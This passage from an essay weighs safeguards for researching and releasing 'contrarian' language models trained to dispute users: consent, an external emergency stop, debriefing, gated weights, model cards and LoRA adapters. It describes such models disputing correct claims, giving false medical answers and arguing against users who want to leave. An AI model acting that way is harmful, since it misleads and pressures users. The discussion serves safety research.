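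A contrarian prompt is easier to block than a contrarian model whose weights have been released. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it almost always refused. The company that runs a model can also close a user's account, but nobody can cut off a user who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. Trained behaviour can also be more consistent than prompted behaviour. Maiya and colleagues found that, on average, fine-tuned personas held up better than prompted ones when the model was told to stop role-playing.

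Anyone can also easily rename the weights file or merge it into another model, and the next user can't read the contrarian trait from the weights as they could from a system prompt. They may notice that the assistant is good at catching their mistakes and trust it more, without realising that it also disputes everything they get right.

There is a fairly strong case for publishing a small, polite contrarian model trained on matters of judgment, because it adds little to what people can already do with a prompt. The case is much weaker for a model trained to deny medical facts or imitate hostile people, because that training can have side effects well beyond disagreement. Other researchers can study such a model without a public release.

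### Which safeguards would help?

Cai and colleagues set three conditions for antagonistic systems. Users must consent after a thorough briefing, the context must suit their state of mind, and designers must clearly explain what the system does and why. They also recommend that designers try the system on themselves first, show new users warnings from earlier users, let users control how antagonistic it is, and provide an emergency stop.

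These conditions work better for a rude model than for one that says false things. People know when an insult hurts and so when to stop, but they don't know when a confident reply about blood thinners has misled them. Someone who agrees to a tough debate also hasn't necessarily agreed to hear false medical advice. Cai and colleagues recommend limiting antagonism to what the user has accepted, which for a contrarian model should mean excluding health, law and safety. The emergency stop should be a button outside the conversation, because a contrarian model might argue with a user who says they want to leave.

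Context is harder to check. Cai and colleagues note that a system may suit a person one day and not the next, and they suggest asking users whether they feel ready. People in a crisis may say they are ready when they are not. In a study, a researcher can screen participants and watch the conversations, but a public chatbot relies on users' own answers.

Telling participants that the model always disagrees can undermine an experiment, because they may discount its answers and the researcher then learns little about ordinary deference. One compromise is to tell them beforehand that it may give false or one-sided answers, and to explain afterwards the exact rule it followed.

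Debriefing then has to correct any false beliefs, and there is some evidence that it can. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy belief. Debriefing should cover the specific claims the contrarian model made, because people who learn only that it was designed to disagree still won't know which claims were false. Debriefing also can't help people the researchers can't reach, including most users of a public chatbot and everyone who only read the comments on r/ChangeMyView.

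Costello and colleagues also found that telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies. The same instruction would make a contrarian model safer, but it would also stop the model from opposing users who are right about a fact. This restriction matters little for studies about matters of judgment. Once the weights are public, though, whoever runs the model can delete the instruction, so it offers little protection.

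Restricting access to trained weights is probably the most useful protection. The Gradient points out that Kilcher could have asked researchers to email him for GPT-4chan, as he did for the logs of the bots' conversations, and that some datasets already require users to state their intentions in a form. An approved user could still leak the model, but fewer people would have it and the developer would know who they were. Access has to be restricted before release, because later restrictions don't remove copies people already have, such as the 1,400 downloads of GPT-4chan.

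A model card takes little effort to write and is worth writing, though it doesn't stop anyone from misusing the model. A contrarian model's card should include how often the model opposes users who are right, and a plain warning against using the model as an agent or to write training data.

Researchers can also publish less than the full model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes each table of weights *W* by adding the product of two thin tables:

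*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a typical width of 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Researchers can publish only *B* and *A*, called an adapter, which has no effect until someone attaches it to the right base model. This makes accidental use less likely, and users can detach the adapter. It won't stop someone determined to misuse the model, since permanently adding *BA* to *W* takes minutes and produces an ordinary-looking model with no label.

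Publishing the training conversations instead of the weights means that anyone who wants the model has to train it themselves, and it lets critics see exactly what the model learned from. But other developers could easily scrape a public file of contrarian replies into their own training data, so the conversations should be available only through the same request form as the weights.
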